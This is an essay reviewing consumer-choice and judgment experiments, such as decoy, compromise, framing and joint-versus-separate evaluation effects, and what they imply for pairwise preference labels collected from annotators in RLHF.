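| What else the page showed | Share choosing the 14-hour battery |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% |
| An unavailable 10-hour battery | 34% |
| An unavailable 16-hour battery | 60% |

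The two available options were the same in every row. A pairwise preference function must assign this pair a single probability, but the observed shares ranged from 34 to 60 percent. If the unavailable battery counts as part of the menu, the rise from 43 to 60 percent also violates regularity. The design resembles an annotation task in which annotators see three responses but judge only two.

*Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992) reported 22 experiments with 100 to 220 participants each. Simonson and Tversky proposed that people weigh an option's disadvantages, relative to the other options on the menu, more heavily than its advantages. The middle option would then do well because it has no large disadvantage against any other option. They call this extremeness aversion.

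Their camera experiment used pictures and descriptions from a shop catalogue. People split evenly between Minolta cameras at $170 and $240. When a $470 model was added, 22 percent chose the cheapest camera, 57 percent the middle one and 21 percent the most expensive. With just over 100 people in each group, the middle camera's rise from 50 to 57 percent is too small to establish a failure of regularity. But among those who chose one of the two original cameras, the middle one's share rose from 50 to 72 percent, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

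Fixed rankings could come close to these figures only in an unusual population, where almost everyone who chose the $470 camera ranked the $170 camera second and the $240 camera last. Simonson and Tversky show that, under plausible conditions, maximising a fixed value produces the opposite pattern: a new extreme option reduces the middle option's share relatively more than the far option's. The compromise effect therefore violates IIA, but unlike the decoy effect, it counts against fixed rankings only if one also accepts an assumption about which tastes are plausible.

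In some experiments, adding a middle option took share mainly from one of the extremes. A $40 cassette player and a $150 one were about equally popular when people saw just those two. When people also saw a $65 player, the shares were 9 percent for the cheapest, 48 for the middle and 43 for the most expensive. People seemed to avoid the lowest quality more than the highest price. In five of seven similar tests the top option's share rose, which violates regularity. The share of the most generous dental insurance plan, for example, went from 43 to 55 percent when a middling plan was added. The groups had only about 40 to 60 people each, so no single rise of this size is very convincing.

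### The same effects in judging rectangles

Trueblood and three colleagues (2013) tested whether such effects require tastes. In *Not Just for Consumers*, they asked 53 students each to pick the largest of three rectangles 720 times. On the key trials, two rectangles had the same area but different proportions, and the third was slightly smaller and similar in shape to one of them.

Across the different kinds of decoy, participants chose the rectangle that resembled the smaller one significantly more often than the other, equally large one. Decoys that were worse on the target's weaker dimension were again the most effective, and 69 percent of participants showed the effect with them. In a separate experiment with 63 students, 66 percent showed the compromise effect, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054).

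These results violate IIA. They do not test regularity directly, since Trueblood and her colleagues never showed the two rectangles alone. Each participant saw both kinds of menu, so the shifts did not come from comparing different groups of people. The researchers concluded that the cause might be the basic process of comparing options rather than anything specific to shopping.

### The case that the decoy effect needs numbers

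Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, noticed that nearly all successful decoy experiments described the options as small tables of numbers. Real shoppers see the picture on a television screen; they do not read that its quality is 7.3. The researchers ran 38 studies and sorted them by how the options were presented:

- With purely numerical attributes, they found a significant decoy effect in four of five cases.
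- With all the numbers available but a picture or verbal description as well, they found one in two of five.
- With at least one attribute that people could see, taste, touch or otherwise judge without a number, they found none in 27.

Their best evidence comes from experiments that presented the same choice in different ways. In two of these, people chose between gambles whose chance of winning appeared either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. In another, they chose between televisions whose picture quality appeared either as a rating or as a photograph.

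| Choice | Target's share without and with the decoy: numbers | Target's share without and with the decoy: pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles for hundreds of dollars | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| Gambles for tens of dollars | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Televisions | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

All three increases in the numerical column were significant, and none of the changes with pictures was significant at the usual level. A much larger repeat of the television study, with 4,033 web users, is harder to interpret. In the numerical version, the target's raw share was 29 percent without the decoy and 28 percent with it. The effect appeared only after Frederick and colleagues assumed that everyone who chose the decoy was answering at random and subtracted an equal number of random answers from the other options.

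They also failed to reproduce any of five earlier studies that had found decoy effects with more natural materials, including two from *Choice in Context* and Trueblood's rectangles. These failures weaken the argument that decoy effects are a general feature of comparison, although a replication can differ from the original in ways that affect the result.

Another of their tests is especially relevant to text. A 1987 experiment had found a decoy effect even with verbal explanations added to numerical quality ratings. Frederick and colleagues reproduced that result with the original materials, but the effect disappeared when they removed the numbers and kept the words. Yang and Lynn, publishing in the same year as Frederick and colleagues, also reported failures to find the effect when pictures or words replaced numbers.

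Numbers might matter because people can use them to calculate how much of one attribute they give up for another, which they can't do with the flavour of a drink. Suppose one car travels 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, a second travels 35 and costs $35,000, and a third travels 36 and costs $42,000. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 between the first and second cars but $7,000 between the second and third, which makes the second car look like a bargain.

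The 27 null results vary in strength. The smallest study with natural materials had 68 participants split between two menus, far too few to detect a change of 9 points, and the largest had 681. Together, the results make it hard to believe that decoys raise the target's share by close to 9 points whenever people choose between real things.

### Decoys that hurt the option they resemble

In one of these studies, people tasted cherry and grape drinks, and some of them also tasted a diluted grape drink. Adding the diluted drink reduced the normal grape drink's share of choices from 53 to 39 percent. Frederick and colleagues call this a repulsion effect and suspect that it may be more common than the ordinary decoy effect when options aren't presented as tables of numbers. They explain it by suggesting that a bad option can taint others of its kind.

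Fixed rankings can easily explain much of the apparent repulsion in their results. Across their 19 studies with natural materials, the target's share fell by an average of 5.9 points when the decoy appeared, and the decoy itself received 6.2 points, so the competitor's share barely changed. This would happen if a few people liked the decoy best and would otherwise have chosen the similar target. An average can hide real effects in opposite directions, but this one gives little sign of a general tendency either way.

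The bottled-water study is an exception. It was the only one of the 27 cases with a significant repulsion effect, in which adding a decoy helps the competitor instead of the target. One brand's share fell from 70 to 52 percent after the researchers added an unappealing water with a crude name. Only 2 percent chose the new water, so the competitor's share must have risen from 30 to about 46 percent. This violates regularity just as an ordinary decoy effect does, so the result supports menu dependence even though it comes from the leading sceptics of the decoy effect.

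The effect is much harder to correct for if its direction can change. A developer who assumed that an inferior response always helps the one it resembles would make the labels worse in cases where it hurts that response.

### What the effect depends on

Huber, Payne and Puto replied to the sceptics in 2014 that the effect occurs only when people notice that one option is clearly better than another and do not already have firm preferences between the main contenders. This is consistent with the original experiments, in which the target and decoy were easy to compare and the students had little reason to care about either beer. These conditions also make the effect harder to refute, since a null result can always mean that the decoy's inferiority was not obvious enough. Frederick and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. In their smaller-stakes gambles, almost nobody chose the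 decoy in either the wheel or the numerical format, which suggests that people saw its inferiority in both.

In an earlier study of choices of beer, cars and television sets, *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993) found that seven variables explained much of the variation in the effect's strength. These included how meaningful the information was, how much people knew about the product, how involved they were in the task, how similar the decoy was to the target, and how popular people thought the decoy was. The role of popularity fits a suggestion by Huber and colleagues that some people want to choose what others would choose. Someone who sees the decoy as a serious option might infer that similar options are popular.

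If the effect depends on uncertain preferences, it should fade as people find out what they like. Liu and Trueblood, in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, tested this with online workers who chose between small counting jobs. A job might require three rounds with 16 shapes or two rounds with 24, so workers had to trade the difficulty of each round against the number of rounds. In one part they only stated a choice, and in another they also had to do the job they picked, with pay that depended partly on their accuracy. The order of the parts varied, so some workers made their stated choices after doing many of the jobs. The analysis of the first experiment included 159 people.

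Decoy and compromise options still affected workers' choices after this experience. Liu and Trueblood suggest that workers had learned how much weight to give to difficulty and length, but continued to compare the jobs with one another rather than judging each one separately.

The effects also ran opposite to the classic ones, so the added jobs made the target less popular, which Liu and Trueblood had not expected. They ran a more conventional experiment with consumer goods and gambles, using the same attribute values, and describe the reversal as quite robust. In their simulations, the reversal arose in more than one way, including from noise in how people perceive the attributes.

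This complicates the sceptics' explanation as well as the original one. Each job was described by two numbers, the format in which Frederick and colleagues had usually found the ordinary effect. Numbers may help to produce a decoy effect, but they do not guarantee its direction. Liu and Trueblood cite other studies with reversed effects and a 2021 review by Spektor and colleagues. They say current research aims to find out when and why effects reverse or vanish.

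### Long texts without numbered attributes

None of these experiments asked people to choose between long texts, so any conclusion about annotators is an inference. The classic decoy effect seems unlikely to be large when annotators read ordinary prose, because responses don't come with printed scores for accuracy or clarity. In the closest test, Frederick and colleagues described options only in words and found no effect.

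Dominance is also hard to see in prose. If two answers give the same medical advice but one leaves out a warning about a drug interaction, an annotator has to compare them closely to notice that the shorter one is worse. It is much easier to see that a beer is worse when it has the same price and a lower rating. For this reason, Huber and colleagues expected dominance to matter less as options gained more attributes.

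In some annotation tasks, annotators score every response for helpfulness and accuracy before choosing, which creates a small table of numbers like those in the beer experiments. When Frederick and colleagues had people rate the picture quality of each television before choosing, the decoy raised the target's share from 34 to 41 percent. When people estimated the chances of winning in the gambles before choosing, the decoy had no such effect. Scoring first might therefore produce a small decoy effect in annotation, or none. Simonson's results suggest another risk, that annotators who expect a supervisor to review their choices may look for a reason that is easy to defend.

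Adding a similar response may more often just split the vote. If a model produces two thorough answers and one brief one, people who like thorough answers can split between the two, and the brief answer can win with a minority of the votes. As in the three-annotator example, IIA then fails even though no annotator's ranking changes, and a pairwise preference function could still be right about every pair.

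Compromise effects are more plausible than decoy effects in long texts, because people only have to see that the responses lie in some order, not that one is clearly worse than another. They can see differences in length before reading anything. The 27 null results concern inferior decoys, so they count much less against compromise effects. People might well choose a 300-word answer more often when it appears between a short answer and a very long one. But there is no good basis for predicting how much more often, because Simonson's average gain of 17.5 points came from products described only by two numbers.

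## Can earlier options change a choice between two responses?

Developers can guard against decoy and compromise effects simply by showing annotators only two responses at a time. With no third response on the screen, nothing can act as a decoy or turn another response into the middle option.

This defence assumes that earlier pairs do not influence how annotators judge the next one. Two annotators judging the same pair may have different background contexts because they saw different options earlier. If the earlier options change their choices, P(y ≻ y' | x) has no single value, even when every menu contains exactly two responses.

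### The same pair after different pairs

Simonson and Tversky tested this in the same 1992 paper as their camera experiment. They proposed that people judge a tradeoff between two attributes partly by comparing it with other tradeoffs they have seen, and called this tradeoff contrast. For example, paying $200 for extra computer memory should seem more attractive to someone who has just seen the same amount of memory priced at $400.

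In the computer experiment, each participant chose one computer from each of three pairs, then from each of two more pairs. In the first three pairs, extra memory cost $4 per kilobyte for half the participants and 50 cents for the other half. The last two pairs were the same for everyone, with extra memory at $2 per kilobyte. Participants who had seen expensive memory chose the computer with more memory 52 percent of the time, and those who had seen cheap memory chose it 18 percent of the time.

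Another experiment used gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or compact discs. An extra coupon meant giving up $15 in the early pairs for one group and $5 for the other, then $10 in the final pairs for both. One participant, picked by lottery, would really receive a chosen gift. A single earlier pair was enough to produce similar shifts with other products:

| Final choice | Earlier pairs | Share after expensive trade-offs | Share after cheap trade-offs |
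|---|---|---|---|
| Computer with more memory | 3 | 52% | 18% |
| Gift with more coupons | 3 | 53% | 27% |
| Computer with more memory | 1 | 62% | 32% |
| Better paper towels | 1 | 72% | 50% |
| More generous dental insurance | 1 | 50% | 21% |

The groups had between about 50 and 110 people each, and both groups in a row chose from the same final options.

Some of these shifts may be reasonable. A person who has seen memory at $4 per kilobyte knows more about the market and can sensibly conclude that $2 is a good price. Simonson and Tversky point out that the gifts are harder to explain this way, because someone who is just willing to give up $10 for a coupon learns nothing about its worth from seeing other gifts. Annotators could experience both kinds of influence. An earlier response might reveal an error in the next one, or it might only make thoroughness seem to require little sacrifice.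 A developer would probably want to keep only the first kind.

The earlier pairs also differed in how widely each attribute varied, and a wide range might make a later difference in that attribute look small. Simonson and Tversky reject this explanation, citing an experiment in which changing the range had no significant effect. The dispute matters little for a pairwise preference function, since an earlier pair can change a later choice under either explanation.

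Most of the products in these experiments were descriptions with numbers attached, a weakness shared with the classic decoy studies. The paper towels are a partial exception because people could inspect samples to judge their quality, though the prices were still numbers. Frederick and colleagues' null results do not settle the matter, because they concern decoys within one menu.

### Weights from the past, comparisons in the present

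*Context-Dependent Preferences*, the 1993 review by the same two researchers, offers a model in which an option's value is the sum of two parts. One depends on the background context and the other on the options now present. For options with two attributes, a schematic version would be

V(y) = w₁(B) v₁(y) + w₂(B) v₂(y) + C(y, M).

The terms have the following meanings:

- B is the background context, and M is the present menu.
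- v₁(y) and v₂(y) measure how good y is on each attribute, such as clarity and thoroughness.
- w₁(B) and w₂(B) are the weights that the person gives to those attributes after meeting the options in B.
- C(y, M) is the net result of comparing y with each of the other options in M.

Simonson and Tversky had already sketched how the weights might change in 1992. In their account, the rate at which a person will trade one attribute for another is a weighted average of a prior rate and the average rate among the options under consideration. Suppose a shopper would normally pay up to $2 per kilobyte of memory and gives the options just seen a weight of one quarter. After seeing memory at $4, the shopper's limit rises to 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = $2.50, and a computer with memory at $2 per kilobyte looks like a bargain. After seeing memory at 50 cents, the limit falls to about $1.63, and the same computer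 looks expensive.

With only two responses on the menu, the difference in value is

V(y) − V(y') = w₁(B)[v₁(y) − v₁(y')] + w₂(B)[v₂(y) − v₂(y')] + [C(y, {y, y'}) − C(y', {y, y'})].

Showing two responses at a time holds the last bracket constant, because that bracket depends only on the pair, but the weights on the first two brackets still depend on B.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Let y be two points clearer than y', and y' three points more thorough than y, and suppose the direct comparison favours neither. An annotator who gives clarity a weight of 0.6 and thoroughness 0.4 finds them equally good, since 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. In the earlier pairs, more thorough answers may have been much less clear. The new trade-off then looks favourable, and the weights might move to 0.5 each, which puts y behind by 0.5. If thoroughness had cost little clarity, the weights might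 move to 0.7 and 0.3, which puts y ahead by 0.5. Feeding these differences into the logistic formula from the Bradley-Terry model gives:

| Earlier pairs | Probability of choosing y |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Thoroughness cost much clarity | 0.38 |
| Thoroughness cost little clarity | 0.62 |

For any one background, a single score for each response would accurately describe this annotator's choices. The error is treating judgments made against different backgrounds as if they came from the same function.

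Absent options also matter in other models. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, suggest that people give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out. An attribute stands out when an option's level on it is far from the average in the choice set or, more generally, in an "evoked set". If annotators compare a response with the answers they have come to expect, the length of a long answer could stand out after many short ones.

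### After the decoy has gone

A decoy might still affect choices after it is removed. Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, asked 118 students to choose products in six categories, including laptops, toothpaste and maple syrup. One group chose from pairs and another from the same pairs with a decoy added, while a small control group did an unrelated task. After five minutes on a different questionnaire, all the students chose among the original two products and a new one that fell between them.

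Students who had seen decoys chose the middle product 31 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for those who had seen only pairs and 49 percent for the control group. Shen and Liu think the decoys helped students work out which attribute they cared about, so they had less need to compromise later. An earlier study by Amir and Levav supports the opposite prediction, that people who use a decoy as a shortcut learn little about their own priorities and should find a compromise more tempting afterwards.

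The evidence is weaker than the reported significance level (p < 0.001) suggests, because the test treated all the choices as independent although each student made six.

In a second experiment, 181 students made six choices between laptops with more memory and laptops with faster processors. For about half the students, every menu also included a decoy that resembled the high-memory laptop but was slower. After another break, both groups chose from the same three laptops. The middle one was about equally popular, at 45 percent among students who had seen only pairs and 44 percent among those who had seen decoys. But 18 percent of the decoy group (17 of 93) chose the high-memory laptop, compared with 6 percent of the other group (5 of 88).

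Shen and Liu instead emphasise a comparison of students who had chosen the high-memory laptop equally often in the first stage. Those who had seen decoys were less likely to choose the middle laptop. But the decoys had changed how often students chose high-memory laptops, so this adjustment undoes the random assignment. The unadjusted shares are easier to interpret, and they fit the idea that earlier menus change the weights people give to attributes.

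Neither experiment directly measures a change in P(y ≻ y' | x), because the final menus contained three options. How long such changes last is also unclear. Shen and Liu cite one study in which preferences formed during the experiment lasted for years and another in which they faded within minutes.

Annotators who see only pairs can still encounter something like a decoy. Suppose one pair contains a thorough answer and a slightly worse version of it, and the next contains the same thorough answer and a brief one. By the second choice, the annotator has read all three answers, so the worse version could influence that choice. The laptop experiments make this plausible, though they did not test a decoy that appeared only in an earlier pair.

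### The pair is itself a context

Even the first pair in a session has a context, because each response affects how the annotator judges the other. Psychologists distinguish joint evaluation, in which people see the options side by side, from separate evaluation, in which they see one at a time. Switching between the two can reverse a preference.

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more on average. The difference between these last two groups was not significant (p = 0.1), but the reversal between seeing both dictionaries and seeing only one was (p < 0.001).

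Hsee explains that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Most students do not know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they know that a torn cover is bad. The number of entries therefore has little effect on their judgment until they see another dictionary with twice as many.

In a second experiment, 112 students offered salaries to two candidates for a programming job. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in the relevant language. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) report in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* that when students evaluated the candidates side by side, they offered an average of $33,200 to the more experienced candidate and $31,200 to the one with better grades. The averages were $26,800 and $32,700, respectively,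 when the candidates were evaluated separately.

The explanation also predicts that the reversal will disappear if people know enough to evaluate each attribute on its own. To test this, Hsee asked 202 students to value two CD players. One held 5 discs and had very low sound distortion, and the other held 20 and had more distortion. Some students knew only that less distortion was better, while others also knew the usual range of distortion on the market.

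| What students knew about distortion | How they saw the players | 5 discs, low distortion | 20 discs, higher distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less is better | Side by side | $228 | $204 |
| Less is better | Separately | $212 | $256 |
| The usual range | Side by side | $222 | $186 |
| The usual range | Separately | $222 | $177 |

Knowing the range removed the reversal and changed the separate valuations far more than the joint ones. The low-distortion player went from $44 behind to $45 ahead when the players were valued separately, while its lead side by side grew from $24 to $36. This gives some support to the defence of pairwise comparison, because side-by-side judgments may depend less on what people know about the usual range.

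Something similar could easily happen with text. A reader can tell from a single answer whether it is polite and well organised, but may not notice what it leaves out until another answer includes it. Readers could therefore prefer the more complete answer in a direct comparison but rate it lower when they read each answer alone.

Side-by-side judgments are sometimes clearly better. In one experiment in Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one, as they should if they could throw the broken pieces away.

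In other cases neither judgment is obviously mistaken. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment about settling a dispute with a neighbour. When people compared two settlements directly, 75 percent found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71 percent gave the equal split the higher rating.

These reversals do not contradict a pairwise preference function, which describes only what people choose side by side. But they limit what a developer can infer from it about users who read one chatbot answer and never see the alternative. A response that wins 70 percent of comparisons may not be the one those users would rate higher.

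### Ratings and rankings of model responses

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) made an early comparison of ratings and pairwise choices for language-model outputs. They generated several responses to each instruction with Alpaca-7B, a small and now outdated model. Annotators rated individual responses from 1 to 7 and, independently, compared pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a response rated 5 beat one rated 4, and checked whether the two formats agreed.

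They disagreed in about 60 percent of cases, for both human annotators and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other, which is unsurprising when two responses can easily get the same rating on a seven-point scale. The formats favoured opposite responses in a much smaller share of cases:

| Annotator | Comparisons | Same result | Tie in one format only | Opposite preferences |
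|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 500 | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | about 42,000 | 42% | 49% | 9% |

Among the human comparisons in which both formats gave a winner, about a third were reversals. Some of these would have occurred without a change in format. Human annotators agreed with one another only about 63 percent of the time even when they all compared pairs, under a scoring rule that gave half credit when only one of the two judgments was a tie. The formats also disagreed more often when the responses were close in quality, as they would if annotators were unsure. Measuring the effect of format would require a baseline in which annotators judged the same responses twice in the same format.

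Bansal and colleagues suggest that annotators attend to different qualities when rating responses than when comparing them, but their examples differ on whether density helps a response more in ratings or in comparisons. They report that annotators could rate denser responses higher and then favour accuracy in a comparison. In another example, annotators preferred a response for its density in the comparison, but it received a lower rating for the same quality.

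The evaluation format also affected which trained system appeared better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its pairwise choices. They used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses, then measured how often people preferred that response to one from a stronger model. When people compared responses directly, the reward model trained on ratings improved Alpaca's win rate by 5.3 percentage points, and the one trained on pairwise choices improved it by 11.2. When people rated responses separately, the improvements were 5 and 4.3 points. Pairwise training no longer had a clear advantage, though the difference is too small to show that ratings produced the better system.

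### A session of many pairs

Collecting ratings instead of comparisons does not remove the influence of earlier options. Hsee and colleagues note that a person who evaluates several options in turn may remember the earlier ones and compare the current one with them. They treat joint and separate evaluation as two ends of a continuum, and an annotation session in either format falls somewhere between them.

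Annotators can also change how they use a rating scale during a session. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a university applicant whose score on an unfamiliar test was 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400. Students who didn't know the range of scores gave the applicant an average rating of 5.1 out of 10 for the lowest score and 5.8 for the highest. Among students who knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. An annotator who starts without knowing how good the model's responses usually are might similarly keep to the middle of the scale at first and use more of it later.

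For pairwise choices, carry-over seems most likely when annotators judge several pairs of responses to the same prompt. They then see the same responses repeatedly and compare them on the same attributes, much as participants in the computer experiment kept trading memory against price. When each pair answers a new prompt, a change in how annotators weigh attributes would have to persist from, say, a question about tax to a request for a poem. The consumer experiments did not test this, since the earlier and later choices came from the same product category.

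Shuffling the pairs prevents a particular pair from always following the same one, but the batch as a whole can still influence annotators. If thorough responses in a batch are nearly always hard to read, annotators will see many unfavourable trade-offs between thoroughness and readability, whatever the order. A batch from a different model could give them a different sense of how much harder to read thorough responses normally are.

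None of these experiments measured carry-over between pairs of model responses. Bansal and colleagues compared formats, and the experiments that varied earlier options used consumer products. A simple, direct test would randomly assign annotators to earlier pairs with different trade-offs, then give them all the same final pair. If the effect were as large as the 30-point shift in the computer experiment with one earlier pair, about 45 judgments per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A shift of 5 points would require nearly 1,600 per group.

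## Do wording and interface change which response people prefer?

People's choices can also change when the same options are described differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the safe programme would save 200 people, while the risky one had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the safe programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the safe one, 400 people would die, and under the risky one, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 22 percent chose the safe programme.

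These answers violate description invariance, the requirement that two descriptions of the same choice lead to the same preference. (Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call it invariance.) Saving 200 people out of 600 is the same outcome as letting 400 die, so someone who maximises the expected value of one fixed utility function would choose the same programme in both versions.

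IIA does not apply to this result, because it compares choices from menus with different contents, and both groups chose from the same two programmes. It would not apply even if the reworded programmes counted as new options, because the two menus would then have no option in common.

A pairwise preference function takes the full text of the prompt x and of each response as input, so it can take their wording into account. For example, it can give an answer that mentions 200 lives saved a different probability of winning from one that mentions 400 deaths. The same applies if the user's prompt uses one description or the other. But the function's input doesn't include the wording around the comparison, such as the question put to annotators, their instructions, and whatever else the interface displays.

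### Changing the question, the training or the display

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) varied the wording and interface of preference questions about a simple driving game. A van crosses a grid towards a destination worth 50 points, losing a point or two on most moves and 50 points if it hits a sheep. The researchers taught all participants the scoring so that everyone had the same goal, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long.

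People can judge such a path in at least two ways. They can count the points it gained, or they can assess how good the decisions along it were by comparing it with the best possible play and taking into account where the van ended up. The two methods favor different paths when, for example, one path picks up a coin while the other heads for the destination.

The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group they tried to steer towards one of these rules. In one experiment, they displayed the relevant numbers beside each path, without telling anyone to use them. In another, they taught people to apply the rule and gave them feedback on practice pairs. In the last, they changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

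| What changed | Rule it favoured | People per group | Choices that fit the rule: control group | Choices that fit the rule: steered group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on display | Points gained | about 40 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on display | Quality of decisions | about 40 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Points gained | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Quality of decisions | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
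| Question | Points gained | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | Quality of decisions | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displayed numbers and training had large effects. Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices about 10 points towards the points rule. Asking about decision-making had no detectable effect, perhaps because most people already judged the paths that way.

The evidence for the wording effect is weaker than its p-value of 0.016 suggests. The test treated more than 400 choices per group as independent, but only nine people in each group made them. The researchers also discarded the data of 33 of the 60 people recruited for this experiment, because of poor comprehension or inattention. Excluding so many people could have made the groups differ despite random assignment.

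Wording can also shift choices in a direction the researchers did not intend. In a follow-up with ten people per group, they added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad result. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to draw attention to the results. Choices moved significantly towards the rule based on the quality of decisions, but not towards the rule based on results.

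After the training, the researchers asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.3 for the decision rule and 4.2 for the points rule, yet the two groups followed their rules equally often. Annotators may therefore produce labels that fit their instructions better than their own opinions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to use this influence to bring people's choices into line with what the learning algorithm assumes about them. But their experiments also show that P(y ≻ y' | x) can differ for the same two paths in the same game, depending on the question and the display. We can infer little about text from the size of these effects because, as the researchers point out, most RLHF for language models concerns single responses, for which the rules they compared largely coincide.

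### When a new wording asks a new question

A consistent person could choose one path for its immediate outcomes and the other for the quality of its decisions, so the question experiment does not clearly violate description invariance.

Annotation questions often call for different kinds of judgment. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points to a large literature in which tiny changes of wording affect people's answers, but also gives examples of questions that differ in substance. Annotators asked "Which best fits company policy?" have to apply the developer's rules. Those asked what most people would find offensive have to estimate other people's views. Those asked whether the system should be able to produce an output are helping to decide how it behaves. Someone might find a joke harmless, expect most people to dislike it, and know that company policy forbids it. That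 person's answers would vary with the question and all be correct.

A pairwise preference function does not represent how the question was worded in either case. If two wordings ask for different judgments, the developer can choose which judgment to ask for. But when the wordings are equivalent, as in the disease problem, there is no obvious reason to treat the answer to either one as the true preference.

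### Answers without a settled preference

Equivalent wordings may lead to different answers because some people have no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is common in annotation, especially when the task involves contested values. They draw on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, giving what political scientists call non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whichever real considerations come to mind.

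Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses, for pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored. They found 683 pairs, and in 136 (20 percent) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They then examined 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. One person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as signs of confusion or inattention, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view.

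These proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency. They also relied on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They did not code what else the person had recently seen. If someone gave the greeting a high score after several poor responses and a low score after several good ones, the researchers would probably classify this as a non-attitude, although the background context would explain it.

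A second dataset, PluriHarms, allowed a test of wording, with 100 people rating how harmful various prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 71 percent of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17 percent were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to increase the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

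Wording may not explain all of these gaps. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so there is no measure of how much a person's ratings vary when the wording stays the same, and the PRISM cases show that this variation can be large. A pairwise function would also receive the two reactor requests as different prompts, so the result is evidence that people's judgments are unstable but not that the function lacks an input it needs.

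People who were more inconsistent than average rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the others did, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is more than random noise. The scale could explain part of the difference, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

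A pairwise preference function can represent some unstable answers because its output is a probability. If a person picks y three times out of four, 0.75 is a reasonable description of a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they object that the same figure can come from people who have no preference at all. The function cannot mark that case. A value of 0.5 could mean that everyone is indifferent, that two groups with strong views cancel out, or that nobody has a view. People without a view will not necessarily split evenly, because something else, such as a response's length or position, may decide their answer.

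### Failing to notice a swapped choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu tested how well people keep track of their own choices. He recruited 50 people online and asked each to pick the better chatbot response in 20 pairs from a public dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response alone and asked the person to justify choosing it. For each person, four of these pages showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

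Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 percent went undetected, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The experiment shows that people usually do not report it when someone replaces their stated preference, and often do not seem to notice. It does not show that wording or layout changed their original choice, because the swap came after the click. A person whose choices never depended on wording or layout could still miss the swap, and a function trained on the original clicks would be unaffected.

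It also does not show that the participants had no preference to begin with. In 69 of the 200 cases, they gave reasons that matched the response they had chosen, even though the other one was on the page. In 42 cases the reasons matched the swapped response, and in 71 they were too vague to match either. Nine participants who had not pointed out any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end, so silence did not always mean that they had noticed nothing. For quality control, a fluent justification is poor evidence that the label records what the annotator preferred.

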